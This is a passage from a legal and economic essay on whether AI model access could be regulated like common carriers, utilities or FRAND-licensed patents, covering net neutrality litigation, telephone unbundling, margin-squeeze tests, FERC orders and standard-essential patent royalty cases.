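Cloud computing is thus the best candidate, followed by API access, with consumer chatbots some way behind. A weakness of the test is that accounting software would pass much of it too. Businesses use it as a means to other ends, rent it as a service and find it expensive to replace, but few people want to regulate it as a common carrier. Sitaraman's marks can help a legislature decide which services to regulate this way, but they don't determine how many marks a service must have to qualify.

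### What counts as unreasonable discrimination

Carriers do not have to charge everyone the same price. Under section 202, courts and regulators ask whether two customers receive a like service, whether the carrier treats them differently, and whether it has a reasonable ground for doing so.

Volume discounts are often lawful. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1892 that a railroad could charge parties of ten or more less per person than someone travelling alone. Suppose Alder charges $40 per customer, but $34 to any firm with more than 10,000 customers, because such firms' steady demand helps it plan its computing. Birch, which has 100 customers, would probably have no grounds for complaint. It would have stronger grounds if the discount were secret, as Standard Oil's preferential railroad rates were, or if Alder had set the threshold so that only a company it partly owned could reach it.

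Priority tiers can be lawful too. PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* explains that section 201 lets carriers sort messages into classes, such as day, night, press and government, and charge different rates for each. Model developers similarly sell cheaper access to customers who can wait for answers. Alder could offer faster responses for $50 if Birch could buy them on the same terms as everyone else. A regulator should object if Alder's own software got the fast service at the standard price, or if Alder slowed the standard service until nobody could use it for live work.

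None of this requires Alder to give anything away. As Sitaraman said on PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, users would still have to pay under fair-access rules.

### The fight over net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites, or from favouring some over others for commercial reasons. In the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), Judge Griffin explained that the legality of these rules depended on two definitions Congress wrote in 1996. Only a telecommunications service, which transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", can be common carriage. An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information.

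For almost twenty years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified internet access as an information service. After an appeals court held that the FCC could impose the kind of neutrality duties it wanted only on common carriers, the agency reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015. It reversed itself in 2018 under President Trump and again in 2024 under President Biden. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 orders under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required them to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024.

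The Sixth Circuit then read the statute for itself and held in January 2025 that broadband is an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve stored information. The FCC objected that telephone service does too, since a caller can learn things from a friend. Judge Griffin replied that the telephone company merely transmits what the speakers create. Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced that the groups defending the rules would not appeal. State net neutrality laws in California and Washington still apply, according to Perkins Coie's *Why the FCC’s Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025).

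The ruling is debatable for broadband, which mostly moves data unaltered, but the same definitions clearly exclude AI models. Everyone in the case agreed that online services offering machine-learning capabilities are information services. The FCC therefore cannot make Alder a common carrier under the present Act, and a federal duty would need a new statute. A clear statute would also be more stable than the broadband rules, which changed four times in ten years and made it hard for the companies that depended on them to plan.

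The 2024 order was also a fairly light form of carriage, because the FCC chose not to regulate broadband prices. That approach would avoid much of the difficulty of setting a price for model access, but Alder could still drive every outside firm out of business by charging them all $75. To prevent this, a neutrality rule would have to require Alder to show that its own drafting software could make a profit while paying $75 for the model.

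### The free-speech objection

A new statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects private editors from government control. Justice Thomas set out the case for carriage in a 2021 opinion on a dispute over President Trump's Twitter account. He argued that some digital platforms resemble telephone companies because they carry other people's speech, offer their services to the public and hold great market power, so lawmakers might be able to make them serve all comers. He added that governments have historically given carriers legal privileges in return, such as protection from some lawsuits, and that platforms have such protection too.

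In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Justice Kagan nevertheless wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it selects and orders posts for a feed like Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere just to get a balance of views it prefers. The Court did not decide how the laws would apply to services such as direct messages. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether removing "hateful" posts is still a human being's expressive choice if a platform leaves the decision to a large language model.

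Ohio instead asked the courts to impose a carriage duty. Its attorney general, Dave Yost, sued in June 2021 to have Google Search declared a common carrier. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) announced that a judge had refused to dismiss the case. Google won in the trial court in August 2025 and on appeal in June 2026.

The law professor Eric Goldman, a fierce critic of the suit, quotes the appeal ruling at length in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026) on his blog. The court reasoned that a telephone company delivers messages substantially as it receives them, whereas Google responds to a query by assembling a new page, which is Google's own expression. Users also pay nothing for search, so a court would have no rate to review, and a ban on discrimination would have to govern the content and order of the results.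 The court concluded that carrier status "would not avoid First Amendment scrutiny; it would trigger it". Goldman joked that a second round of lawsuits might try the same theory on AI answers.

### A telephone line or an editor

A model is even less like a telephone line than a search engine. Google's results link to pages that other people wrote, but a model composes each answer. Its developer also trains it to use a certain tone, decline some requests and handle political questions in a particular way. A state that ordered Alder's chatbot to give equal space to both sides of the abortion debate would be regulating something close to editorial judgment.

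The court's point about prices, however, supports treating API access as common carriage. Alder charges for its model and can measure how fast it responds, so a regulator could compare what Birch and other customers pay, and how long they wait, without reading the model's answers. Who appears to be speaking also matters. When Birch's software drafts a lease, neither the landlord nor the tenant takes the text for Alder's opinion, so Alder is more like a hired translator than a newspaper.

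A business that makes something new for each customer can still be publicly regulated. Waite's list of regulated trades in *Munn* included bakers and millers, who turn grain into flour. But these trades don't produce speech, so *Munn* cannot settle the constitutional question. The most defensible carriage duty for models would cover admission, price and speed, but not the content of answers.

### Lawful uses that a developer forbids

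Suppose Alder's usage policy forbids gambling adverts aimed at particular people. Cedar, a marketing company, wants to use Alder's model to write such adverts in a state where they are legal.

A neutrality rule would probably let Alder refuse Cedar, provided it refused all gambling advertisers. According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, Ramzanali and Rajan's draft rule bans unjust or unreasonable discrimination "among similarly situated users". Cedar would have a strong complaint if Alder let a large casino group write gambling adverts, or wrote them with its own marketing product. Otherwise the dispute would be about who counts as similarly situated. Alder would compare Cedar with other gambling advertisers, whom it also turns away, while Cedar would compare itself with shoe advertisers, who put the same load on Alder's servers. Lawmakers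 would do well to specify in the statute which comparison applies.

A full duty to serve is stricter. Carriers can turn away people who won't pay or who endanger others, but they normally can't refuse customers because they disapprove of their lawful business. A telephone company cannot refuse a line to a licensed bookmaker just because its directors oppose gambling. Alder would need a practical reason to refuse Cedar, such as evidence that the adverts often led to fraud.

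Alder might reply that it never offered its model for gambling adverts and so never held itself out as serving Cedar. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG’s Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025) reports that the Ohio trial judge accepted a similar argument, finding that Google does not offer to provide search results indifferently. Taken far enough, this argument would let any firm escape the duty by announcing that it discriminates. To prevent that, a statute could itself define the covered service, for example as general-purpose API access, and require every restriction to be reasonable.

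Even then, Cedar might get an account but no adverts, because Alder could train the model to decline such requests from anyone. The free-speech objection would be strongest if a regulator ordered Alder to retrain the model. The regulator could still check whether the model declined Cedar's requests more often than identical requests from other customers.

The most prominent dispute over lawful uses involved the American military. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

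In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and Anthropic free to refuse its demands. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label in a separate case, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

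No carriage duty applied to Anthropic. A neutrality rule would have let it keep both limits if it imposed them on all customers. Under a full duty to serve, it would have had to justify each one. It could defend the limit on killing by arguing that the model is too unreliable to choose targets, much as a carrier may refuse cargo that its wagons cannot hold safely. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend this way, because a model might be very good at surveillance. The objection to that use is mainly moral, and carriage law gives little weight to a carrier's moral objections to lawful business. Governments also help decide what is lawful, so under a full duty to serve they could legalise a use and then demand it as customers. A neutrality rule largely avoids that danger but helps Cedar much less.

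## Wholesale access in telephone, gas and electricity networks

Common carriage would entitle Birch to buy what Alder already sells to the public. Wholesale access, or unbundling, goes further and often requires the owner of a network to rent out parts it has never sold separately. In the 1990s American and European regulators imposed this duty on telephone, gas and electricity companies. They also took on the detailed supervision that Justice Scalia thought unsuitable for judges.

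### Three ways into the local telephone network

A court settlement of 1982 split AT&T's long-distance business from its local companies, but the local companies kept their regional monopolies. Congress tried to end those monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Anyone starting a local telephone company faced two obstacles. Customers would not join a network that couldn't reach everyone else's telephones, and running a second wire into every house would cost far too much. The U.S. Code's *§ 251. Interconnection* (2011) gives entrants three ways round these obstacles:

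- **Interconnection.** The established company, or incumbent, must connect its network to the entrant's at any technically feasible point. The quality must at least equal what the incumbent provides to itself. An entrant with 100 customers can then offer them calls to everybody.
- **Leased elements.** The entrant can rent individual pieces of the network, such as the local loop (the line between a home and the telephone exchange), and combine them with its own equipment.
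- **Resale.** The entrant can buy the incumbent's finished service at a wholesale price and sell it under its own name, without owning any network at all.

The incumbent must also let entrants install equipment in its buildings and give public notice of technical changes that affect them.

An entrant that owns a switch but no lines might ask the incumbent telephone company to rent it 5,000 loops, the lines that run to customers' premises. The two companies negotiate first. Under 47 U.S.C. § 252, either may ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate between the 135th and the 160th day after the entrant's request, and the commission must settle every open issue within nine months of the entrant's request. The commission then publishes the agreement, and the incumbent must offer the same terms to any other carrier that wants them, so later entrants can avoid most of the negotiation.

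Europe concentrated on the local loop. EUR-Lex's *Unbundled access to the local loop* explains that incumbents had to meet reasonable requests for access from 31 December 2000. According to a 2000 text on EU Monitor, a rival could rent a customer's copper line outright and take over the whole relationship, or rent only the line's high frequencies for broadband while the incumbent kept carrying telephone calls on it. EU law also made dominant operators publish a reference offer, a standing statement of what rivals could rent and on what terms. Entrants could therefore start from published terms, whereas American entrants had to start by negotiating. The *Minimum List of Items to Be Included in a Reference Offer* (2020) specifies what the offer must contain.

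### Gas pipelines and power lines

American gas pipelines used to buy gas at the well and sell it to city distributors bundled with transport. In the 1980s the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) encouraged pipelines to carry other sellers' gas as well. But FERC's *Order No. 636* (1992) found that pipelines gave these sellers' gas worse transport than their own, particularly when demand peaked. Distributors have to supply homes with heating gas through the winter, so they will not sign long contracts with a seller whose gas might not arrive in January.

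Order 636 made pipelines separate the sale of gas from its transport at a point near the gas fields. From there, a pipeline's own gas had to travel on the same terms as everyone else's. FERC also created a "no-notice" service for distributors worried about reliability. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC Order 636 nod completes gas transportation decontrol* adds that pipelines had to share information through computerised bulletin boards, and that customers could transfer pipeline capacity they did not need. FERC continued to regulate transport, which it considered a natural monopoly, but let pipelines sell gas at market prices.

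Four years later FERC did something similar for electricity in *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), better known as Order 888. Every utility under its authority that owned transmission lines had to publish a tariff open to all and use that tariff for its own new wholesale trades. Each utility also had to state separate prices for generation and transmission, and get its information about the lines from the same electronic system as its customers. FERC expected the order to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

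The law already let a customer ask FERC for an individual order, and FERC had required access in 12 of the 14 cases it had acted on. But FERC considered this procedure inadequate because the delay alone put customers at a severe disadvantage.

FERC reasoned that a utility subject to its own tariff would have an incentive to write a fair one. This holds for service conditions but much less for price. When a utility pays its own transmission business $20, the money stays within the company, while a competitor that pays the same $20 loses it. Regulators therefore still need to supervise prices even when the tariff treats everyone equally.

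### How regulators set the rent

The 1996 Act contains two pricing formulas. For leased elements, the price must reflect the cost of providing the element and may include a reasonable profit. The FCC interpreted "cost" to mean total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. Under this method, a state commission estimates what the element would cost with the most efficient technology currently available, assuming only that the existing exchange buildings stay where they are. It then adds a reasonable share of common costs, such as head-office expenses. The commission disregards what the incumbent originally spent. If an old loop costs its owner $18 a month, but an efficient new one would cost $11 and the loop's share of common costs is $1, the price is $12 a month.

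The attraction is that entrants do not pay for past waste, and the regulator depends less on the incumbent's accounts. The incumbents objected that such low rents would stop anyone from building. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), Justice Breyer largely agreed with them. He asked why an entrant would build a line if it could rent one for the same price or less. He also raised the investment objection that the Court later repeated in *Trinko*, and said the incumbent would bear the cost of most failures alone. Breyer accepted that rivals should share facilities that would be wasteful to duplicate, such as a railway bridge over the Mississippi, but he thought meaningful competition would come only from the parts that firms did not share.

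Justice Souter, writing for the majority, upheld TELRIC. State commissions usually set rates for three or four years, so a firm that built something cheaper would keep its advantage for a while. The commissions could also allow for faster depreciation or riskier capital. Entrants said they had invested $55 billion in new facilities in the four years after the Act, and the incumbents did not dispute it. Justice Breyer replied that nobody knew how much the entrants would have invested under other rules.

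The two justices were partly talking about different facilities. A low rent does little harm if building a second line would make no sense, but it can do a lot if a competitor would otherwise build one. The choice of which elements to include therefore matters about as much as the pricing formula.

For resale, the Act sets the wholesale price at the retail price minus the costs the incumbent avoids by not serving the customer itself, such as marketing and billing. If telephone service sells for $30 and the incumbent saves $5, the wholesale price is $25. Regulators can apply this formula without modeling a hypothetical network. It also preserves the incentive to build, because the incumbent keeps its profit on the network and an entrant that can provide the service itself for less than $25 gains by doing so. But a reseller can undercut the incumbent only by handling marketing and billing for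 less than $5, and the wholesale price still includes any monopoly profit. The FCC has since stopped applying its resale pricing rules, beginning with the larger carriers in 2019.

The two formulas give very different access prices for Alder. If Alder avoided all $30 of its other costs by supplying Birch instead, retail-minus pricing would set the access price at $70, and Birch would only break even. A cost-based price would start from the $10 running cost and add some share of the cost of training the model.

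### A margin squeeze in numbers

A network owner can obey a duty to supply and still drive its rivals out of the market. For example, an owner might charge its own customers 30 a month and charge a rival 20 for the wholesale line. The rival spends another 12 on billing, marketing and support, so it spends 32 per customer and loses 2. The owner's retail business also spends 12, so the rival is equally efficient and loses money only because the gap between the two prices is too small to cover that cost. If the line costs the owner 8, the owner earns 10 on each of its own customers.

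To test for a squeeze, a regulator asks whether the owner's retail arm would make a profit if it paid the wholesale price. In this example, it would not. The gap between the wholesale and retail prices has to be at least 12, so the owner must either cut the wholesale price to 18 or raise the retail price to 32.

A squeeze can begin with a price cut that customers welcome. At a retail price of 35, the rival earns 3 on each customer. The owner then cuts its retail price to 30 but leaves the wholesale price at 20. This costs the owner 5 on each of its own customers, which it recovers only if it can raise the price again after the rival has gone. Forcing the retail price up would stop the squeeze but make customers pay more now, so lowering the wholesale price is usually the better remedy if it can be lowered.

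The test also protects only rivals that are as efficient as the owner. A small company that spends 15 where the owner spends 12 would lose money at a wholesale price of 18, even though the owner would pass the test. A regulator that wants to help new firms grow may allow for their higher costs, but then customers pay for some inefficiency.

European competition law treats a margin squeeze as an abuse in itself. The European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom €12.6 million in 2003 because for several years it had charged rivals more for a local line than its own customers paid. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2010, even though the German regulator had approved the company's charges. American antitrust law offers much less protection, so a squeezed rival there depends mostly on a regulator. The Supreme Court ruled in *linkLine* (2009) that a firm with no antitrust duty to supply a rival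 need not leave it a profitable margin.

### Slow repairs and withheld information

Price is the easiest part of a wholesale deal to observe. A network owner that has to charge rivals a low price may give them worse service. It can take three weeks to connect a rival's customer and three days to connect its own, or send its best engineers to fix its own customers' faults. It can tell its retail arm about exchange upgrades months before it tells anyone else. Customers usually blame the rival for the poor service. Verizon's failure to fill rivals' orders in New York, which led to *Trinko*, is an example.

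The basic protection is a duty of equal treatment. Until 1994, FERC tested for discrimination by electricity companies mostly by comparing how a utility treated different outside customers. That year it began also comparing how the utility treated outside customers with how it treated itself. An owner that treated all its rivals equally badly would have passed the older test.

Regulators then need figures to enforce equal treatment. They can make an owner report how long it takes to install lines and repair faults for its own customers and for its rivals', and fine it if the gap grows too wide. If an owner installs its own customers' lines in four days on average and its rivals' in nine, it has to explain the difference, which might be that a rival has mostly rural customers. These measurements work well because a telephone line is either connected or not, so everybody can agree on the date.

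Functional separation changes the owner's organisation as well. Order 888 required utilities to separate the employees who ran transmission from those who sold power, so that the sales staff would know no more about the lines than their competitors did. Some consumer states and independent power producers wanted utilities to put the two businesses into separate corporations, but FERC decided this was not yet necessary. By 1999 FERC had concluded that separating the staff still left too much opportunity for discrimination, and it encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had recommended such operators before FERC issued Order 888.

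In Britain, BT, the former state telephone monopoly, agreed in 2005 to put its local network into a separate division called Openreach. Openreach had to sell the main wholesale products to BT's own retail business and to its rivals at the same price, on the same timetable and through the same ordering systems, so any fault in those systems would affect BT as well as its rivals. But BT still controlled Openreach's budget, and the regulator, Ofcom, later decided that this gave BT too much influence over where Openreach invested. In 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, although BT still owns it.

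Functional separation makes discrimination harder, but the parent company still profits from discriminating. Both regulators started with this milder form of separation and later wanted more, which suggests that it was not enough.

### Would the same methods work for AI?

Wholesale access was workable in these industries because the product changed slowly, regulators could estimate its cost and measure its quality, the bottleneck lasted, and an expert agency already existed. AI models only partly meet these conditions.

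In 1997, regulated local telephone companies wrote off their equipment over 14.4 years on average, so an entrant could wait nine months for an arbitration and still use the lines it won for years. Birch could win a similar arbitration, but Alder might have replaced the model by then. Defining the product as whatever model Alder's own drafting software uses at the time, instead of a particular version, would help because the right would carry over to each new model without another hearing.

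Estimating costs was difficult even for telephone lines. Justice Breyer described one model that cut its estimate of a company's expenses by 27% because railway regulation had once brought similar savings. The majority was less worried because state commissions usually took some predictions from each side's model and reached a result. The cost of running an AI model is probably no harder to measure than the cost of a telephone line. Training costs are the problem, because a developer pays them in advance, uses the model in many products and does not know how long the model will stay competitive.

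Suppose Alder spends $500 million on training and has 2.5 million customers across all its products. Recovering that money takes $20 per customer per month if the model lasts ten months, and $40 if it lasts five. With the $10 running cost, the access price is either $30 or $50, depending on how long the model is expected to last, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

TELRIC would make this worse. By the end of the year, better methods might let another developer build an equivalent model for $100 million. A regulator basing rates on the most efficient current technology would then allow Alder only $4 a month for training instead of $20. Generous depreciation could correct for this, as the FCC's rules permitted, but the regulator would again have to guess the model's useful life. Breyer's objection is stronger for frontier models than for copper wire, because several companies are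 spending heavily to build competing models, while few would have built a second set of telephone lines whatever the rent.

Quality is just as hard to regulate. A regulator can time Alder's responses and count its failures, but it is harder to tell whether an answer is worse than it should be. Alder could serve Birch a slightly weaker version of the model or reduce how much the model reasons before answering Birch's requests. The regulator could send identical requests through Alder's own software and through Birch's access to the model, then compare the results, but answers vary from one attempt to the next. Alder's software also adds its own instructions and tools, so it could produce a better draft even without discrimination.

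An Openreach-style rule would avoid some of this measurement. Alder's drafting team would have to buy model access through the same API as Birch, at the same published price and from the same release date. If the API was slow or the model was poor, Alder's own product would suffer too. But Alder's two teams could no longer work together as closely, so customers could lose some of the benefits of joint design. Alder could also train the model to work especially well with its own software and then offer it to everyone, in which case Birch would get the same model but it would be worth less to Birch.

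The telephone bottleneck lasted long enough to justify elaborate access rules, but the rules have outlasted it. In the Federal Register (2025), the FCC reports that incumbents' traditional switched lines have shrunk to 3.1% of the voice market, and it proposes to end the incumbents' special interconnection duties by the end of 2028. The International Center for Law & Economics supports the proposal, arguing that the old rules discourage companies from upgrading to internet-based networks. INCOMPAS, a trade group for competitive carriers, agrees in its *Reply Comments Advancing IP Interconnection NPRM* (2026) that the framework needs modernising but wants the FCC to lead the transition. Leadership in AI models has already changed hands within a few years, so any wholesale duty on Alder should expire unless the regulator renews it.

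The last condition is a standing regulator with technical staff. The FCC, FERC and the state commissions had supervised their industries for decades before they opened them to rivals, and they already collected accounts and service records. No American agency has comparable powers over the price and terms of AI services. A legislature could create one, but the new agency would have to learn the industry while it was changing.

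### Wheeler's lesson from 1996

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, draws a more encouraging lesson from the 1996 Act. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he argues that Congress was right not to predict how digital technology would develop. It instead gave the FCC, an expert agency, the job of finding and opening chokepoints, and the agency undertook more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to do so. Wheeler wants lawmakers to regulate how powerful AI firms behave instead of what their models can do.

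He thinks models are starting to become a commodity, and that developers will move into applications for higher profits, much as AT&T moved into local service when long-distance calls became cheap. The danger is that these developers will then use their control of chips, computing or models against independent applications. He proposes a two-step system under an independent agency. Firms would first have to offer essential inputs on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, as far as security and safety allow. The agency would then deal with harms such as fraud and civil-rights violations.

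This argument is in some tension with itself, because if models become a commodity, Birch can buy one from another developer and hardly needs a right to Alder's. Wheeler's case is stronger for a developer that also controls something else, such as the product through which customers reach applications. He also concedes that "scale won" in telecommunications despite the Act, and that competition policy needs constant vigilance.

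Wheeler is right that a rule about behaviour stays useful longer than a rule about technology. But besides a general ban on discrimination, the 1996 Act contained pricing formulas, deadlines and arbitration, which took up much of the regulators' time. Wheeler says that his first step is "not micromanagement", yet an agency would still have to decide on a fair price for model access.

The margin-squeeze test looks like that agency's best starting point. It requires the retail price of Alder's software and its other costs, but not an estimate of training costs or the model's lifespan. With the usual figures, it would cap the access price at $70, which preserves Alder's incentive to build but may do little to lower prices for customers.

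Even this test can give the wrong result if the agency applies it only to the average customer. Alder sells its software for a flat $100 a month, while Birch might pay for each request. If an average lawyer runs up $40 a month in access charges and a heavy user $90, Alder passes the test on average, but Birch loses $20 a month on every heavy user. The agency would have to test the main groups of customers separately, or make Alder offer Birch a flat rate too.

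## FRAND licensing: fair terms without a fixed tariff

Regulators of telephone and energy networks set or supervise prices themselves. In the phone industry, by contrast, patent owners promise in advance to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms and then negotiate a price with each user. A court sets the price only if they cannot agree. This approach is appealing for AI models because no agency is ready to set their prices.

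### Patents that every phone maker must use

Phones have to work with other companies' networks all over the world, so competing firms agree on technical standards such as 4G through bodies like the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). If a standard requires a patented method, the patent is called standard-essential, because nobody can make a compliant phone without using it. The main 4G standard has more than 4,700 such patents, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015).

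When ETSI learns that a standard may need a patent, it asks the owner for an irrevocable promise to license on FRAND terms. If the owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technology, and it may stop work on the standard if there is none. The UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020) explains that owners have an incentive to take part because inclusion in the standard guarantees a market, while technologies left out may disappear. Any phone maker can enforce the promise, even though the owner made it to ETSI. But ETSI does not define FRAND terms or check whether a patent is valid or essential to the standard.

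### Hold-up and hold-out

Suppose two methods of saving battery power compete for a place in a standard, and the better one is worth $1 more per phone. Before the choice, its owner can charge at most $1 more than the other owner. Once the standard includes it and manufacturers have built their factories, no company can sell phones without it. The owner could then demand $20, which is known as hold-up.

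Users can also exploit owners, which is called hold-out. A manufacturer can read the patent and use the method without paying. The owner must then sue country by country, which is slow and expensive. If a court will award at most the $0.90 per phone that the manufacturer should have paid anyway, the manufacturer has little reason to settle early.

English courts use a FRAND injunction, which bans infringing sales but lapses if the user takes a FRAND licence. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd*, its purpose is to limit both hold-up and hold-out, by preventing the owner from using the ban to extract more than a fair rate and the user from continuing to sell without paying one.

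In *Huawei v ZTE*, the CJEU considered when a dominant owner that has made a FRAND promise may seek an injunction. It described a sequence of steps:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, including the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The user responds in good faith and without stalling. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
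5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer and the user is already using the patent, the user provides security, such as a bank guarantee, and accounts for its past use.

The two sides can then agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. An owner that skips its steps may be abusing its dominant position, but a user that skips its own steps can't raise that abuse as a defence. The owner can sue for damages without taking these steps, since a damages claim doesn't keep products off the market. The UK Supreme Court later held in *Unwired Planet* that an owner must always give some notice before seeking an injunction but need not follow the rest of the sequence exactly.

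### A worldwide licence from an English court

Unwired Planet, a patent-licensing company, bought a patent portfolio covering 42 countries from Ericsson. It sued Huawei in England, where the courts found two of its UK patents valid and essential. The trial judge then set royalties for a worldwide licence and ordered Huawei to take the licence or stop infringing in Britain.

Huawei objected that 64% of its relevant sales were in China or in countries where Unwired had no patents, and that an English judge had no power to rule on Chinese patents. The Supreme Court replied that the judge had not ruled on them but had priced the portfolio as a whole, as companies do in practice, knowing that some of its patents were probably invalid. A licence could also provide for lower royalties if foreign courts struck down important patents. This is a sensible way to avoid dozens of lawsuits, but Huawei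 had a point about patent quality. When Conversant, another licensing company, put forward 15 Chinese patents for trial, the courts found 14 of them invalid or not infringed.

Huawei also wanted the lower rate that Unwired had given Samsung when Unwired was close to insolvency. The UK Supreme Court refused, holding that a patent owner must offer everyone a single price list based on the value of the portfolio, but need not match its best past deal. The non-discrimination duty is therefore weaker here than in the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which lets a new telephone company claim the terms that another has obtained.

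### Two ways to find a rate

The top-down method starts with the total royalty a manufacturer should pay all patent owners and gives each owner a share. If the total is 6% of the price of a $300 phone, the owners together receive $18 per phone. An owner with 5% of the relevant patents gets 5% of that, or $0.90.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. No manufacturer gets a single bill for the whole standard, so a court must estimate the total, sometimes from companies' own public statements. Counting patents to find an owner's share assumes that each owner's patents are equally valuable on average. Owners also declare too many patents, partly because ETSI asks for declarations before anyone knows what the final standard will require. Modest errors add up. A burden of 8% and a share of 7%, for example, would give $1.68 instead of $0.90. And if the royalty is a percentage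 of the phone's price, the same patents earn $3 on a $1,000 phone, even though the extra $700 may have paid for unrelated features such as a better camera.

The other method uses comparable licences, which are deals companies have already made. If the owner of a larger portfolio charges $2.40 a phone and the smaller portfolio is worth a third as much, the rate is $0.80. The court must assume that it can compare the portfolios and that the earlier price was fair. Real licences often combine a lump sum, payment for past use and rights to the other side's patents, so experts have to work out what each part of the payment was for. The new rate will include some of the earlier hold-up if the manufacturer paid $2.40 only because it feared an injunction, and it will be too low if the earlier owner was desperate for cash.

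### Three courts and three prices

Samsung and ZTE use each other's patents, and in 2026 they disagreed about how much Samsung should pay to balance the exchange. Samsung proposed no more than $200 million and ZTE wanted $731 million, according to Linklaters' *Samsung v ZTE*. London's High Court set the figure at $392 million for five years. A court in Chongqing chose ZTE's figure of $731 million, for six years. A court in Munich declined to set a binding worldwide rate but said it would have arrived at about $640 million for five years.

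Much of the disagreement between London and Munich concerned a licence that ZTE granted Apple in 2020, when ZTE was under pressure from American sanctions. The London judge used the licence as his benchmark and in effect raised its price by 21% to correct for ZTE's weak position (*As Many as Three Incompatible FRAND Judgments Before Breakfast*, 2026). The Munich judges thought the same weakness made the licence useless, and instead worked top-down from the total royalty burden on a phone. *Continued FRAND Divergence* (Al-Marzoog, Reiser et al., 2026) sets out the Munich calculation. The judges put the total burden at 8%, or $13.60 a phone, and assumed that ZTE's share was 5.7%, which made its royalty about $0.78. They then took off 30% for Samsung's large volumes and added 10% for its conduct in the negotiations.

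WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) points out that the Munich court cited no evidence for the 8%. At 5%, the royalty would have been about $0.48. The London judge had refused to use the top-down method even as a check, because small changes in the assumptions changed the result so much. Method does not explain the whole gap, however, since the courts also disagreed about what an earlier licence between the companies covered.

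 Both kinds of disagreement would arise in AI contracts too.

Even courts in the same country can set very different payments. In *Optis v Apple*, a dispute over 4G patents, an English trial judge set Apple's payment at $56.43 million and the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million plus interest. McDermott (2026), in *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, reports that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both figures in December 2026. The trial judge had devised his own valuation method, and the parties learned of it only from his draft judgment, according to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). A new judge will set a price for sales going back to 2013. Courts hear only the disputes that companies fail to settle, so these cases probably exaggerate how uncertain ordinary licences are. But companies settle based on what they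 expect a court to decide, and in this case they could hardly have predicted the decisions.

### The EU's abandoned regulation

In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have supplied some of the missing facts. The proposal included an EU-wide register of standard-essential patents and random checks on whether they were essential, according to Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates*. Better counts of essential patents would have made the top-down method more reliable, but would not have determined the total royalty burden.

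The European Parliament supported the bill, but it stalled in the Council, where national governments vote. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and decided in July to withdraw it. ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament's suit against European Commission's decision* quotes a Commission vice-president explaining that Europe "needs less bureaucracy". Patent owners welcomed the withdrawal and licensees criticised it.

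Parliament sued in November 2025, arguing that the Commission had ended the legislative process without legitimate grounds and failed to explain its reasons (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 14 November 2025*, 2026). Members backed the lawsuit by 334 votes to 294 (Euronews, 2025). A victory would at most return the bill to the Council, which had blocked it. Britain is still looking for its own procedure. *UK Government to Explore ‘Court-Anchored’ FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases* (Brachmann, 2026) describes government plans from October 2026 for guidelines and more transparent licensing.

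### Interfaces, training data and models

FRAND would suit AI interfaces best. Suppose a standards body wants a common way for AI assistants to book appointments through other companies' software, and Alder owns a patent on part of it. The body can ask Alder for a FRAND promise before it adopts the standard, as ETSI does. Or it could insist on free licences, which would avoid the pricing problem.

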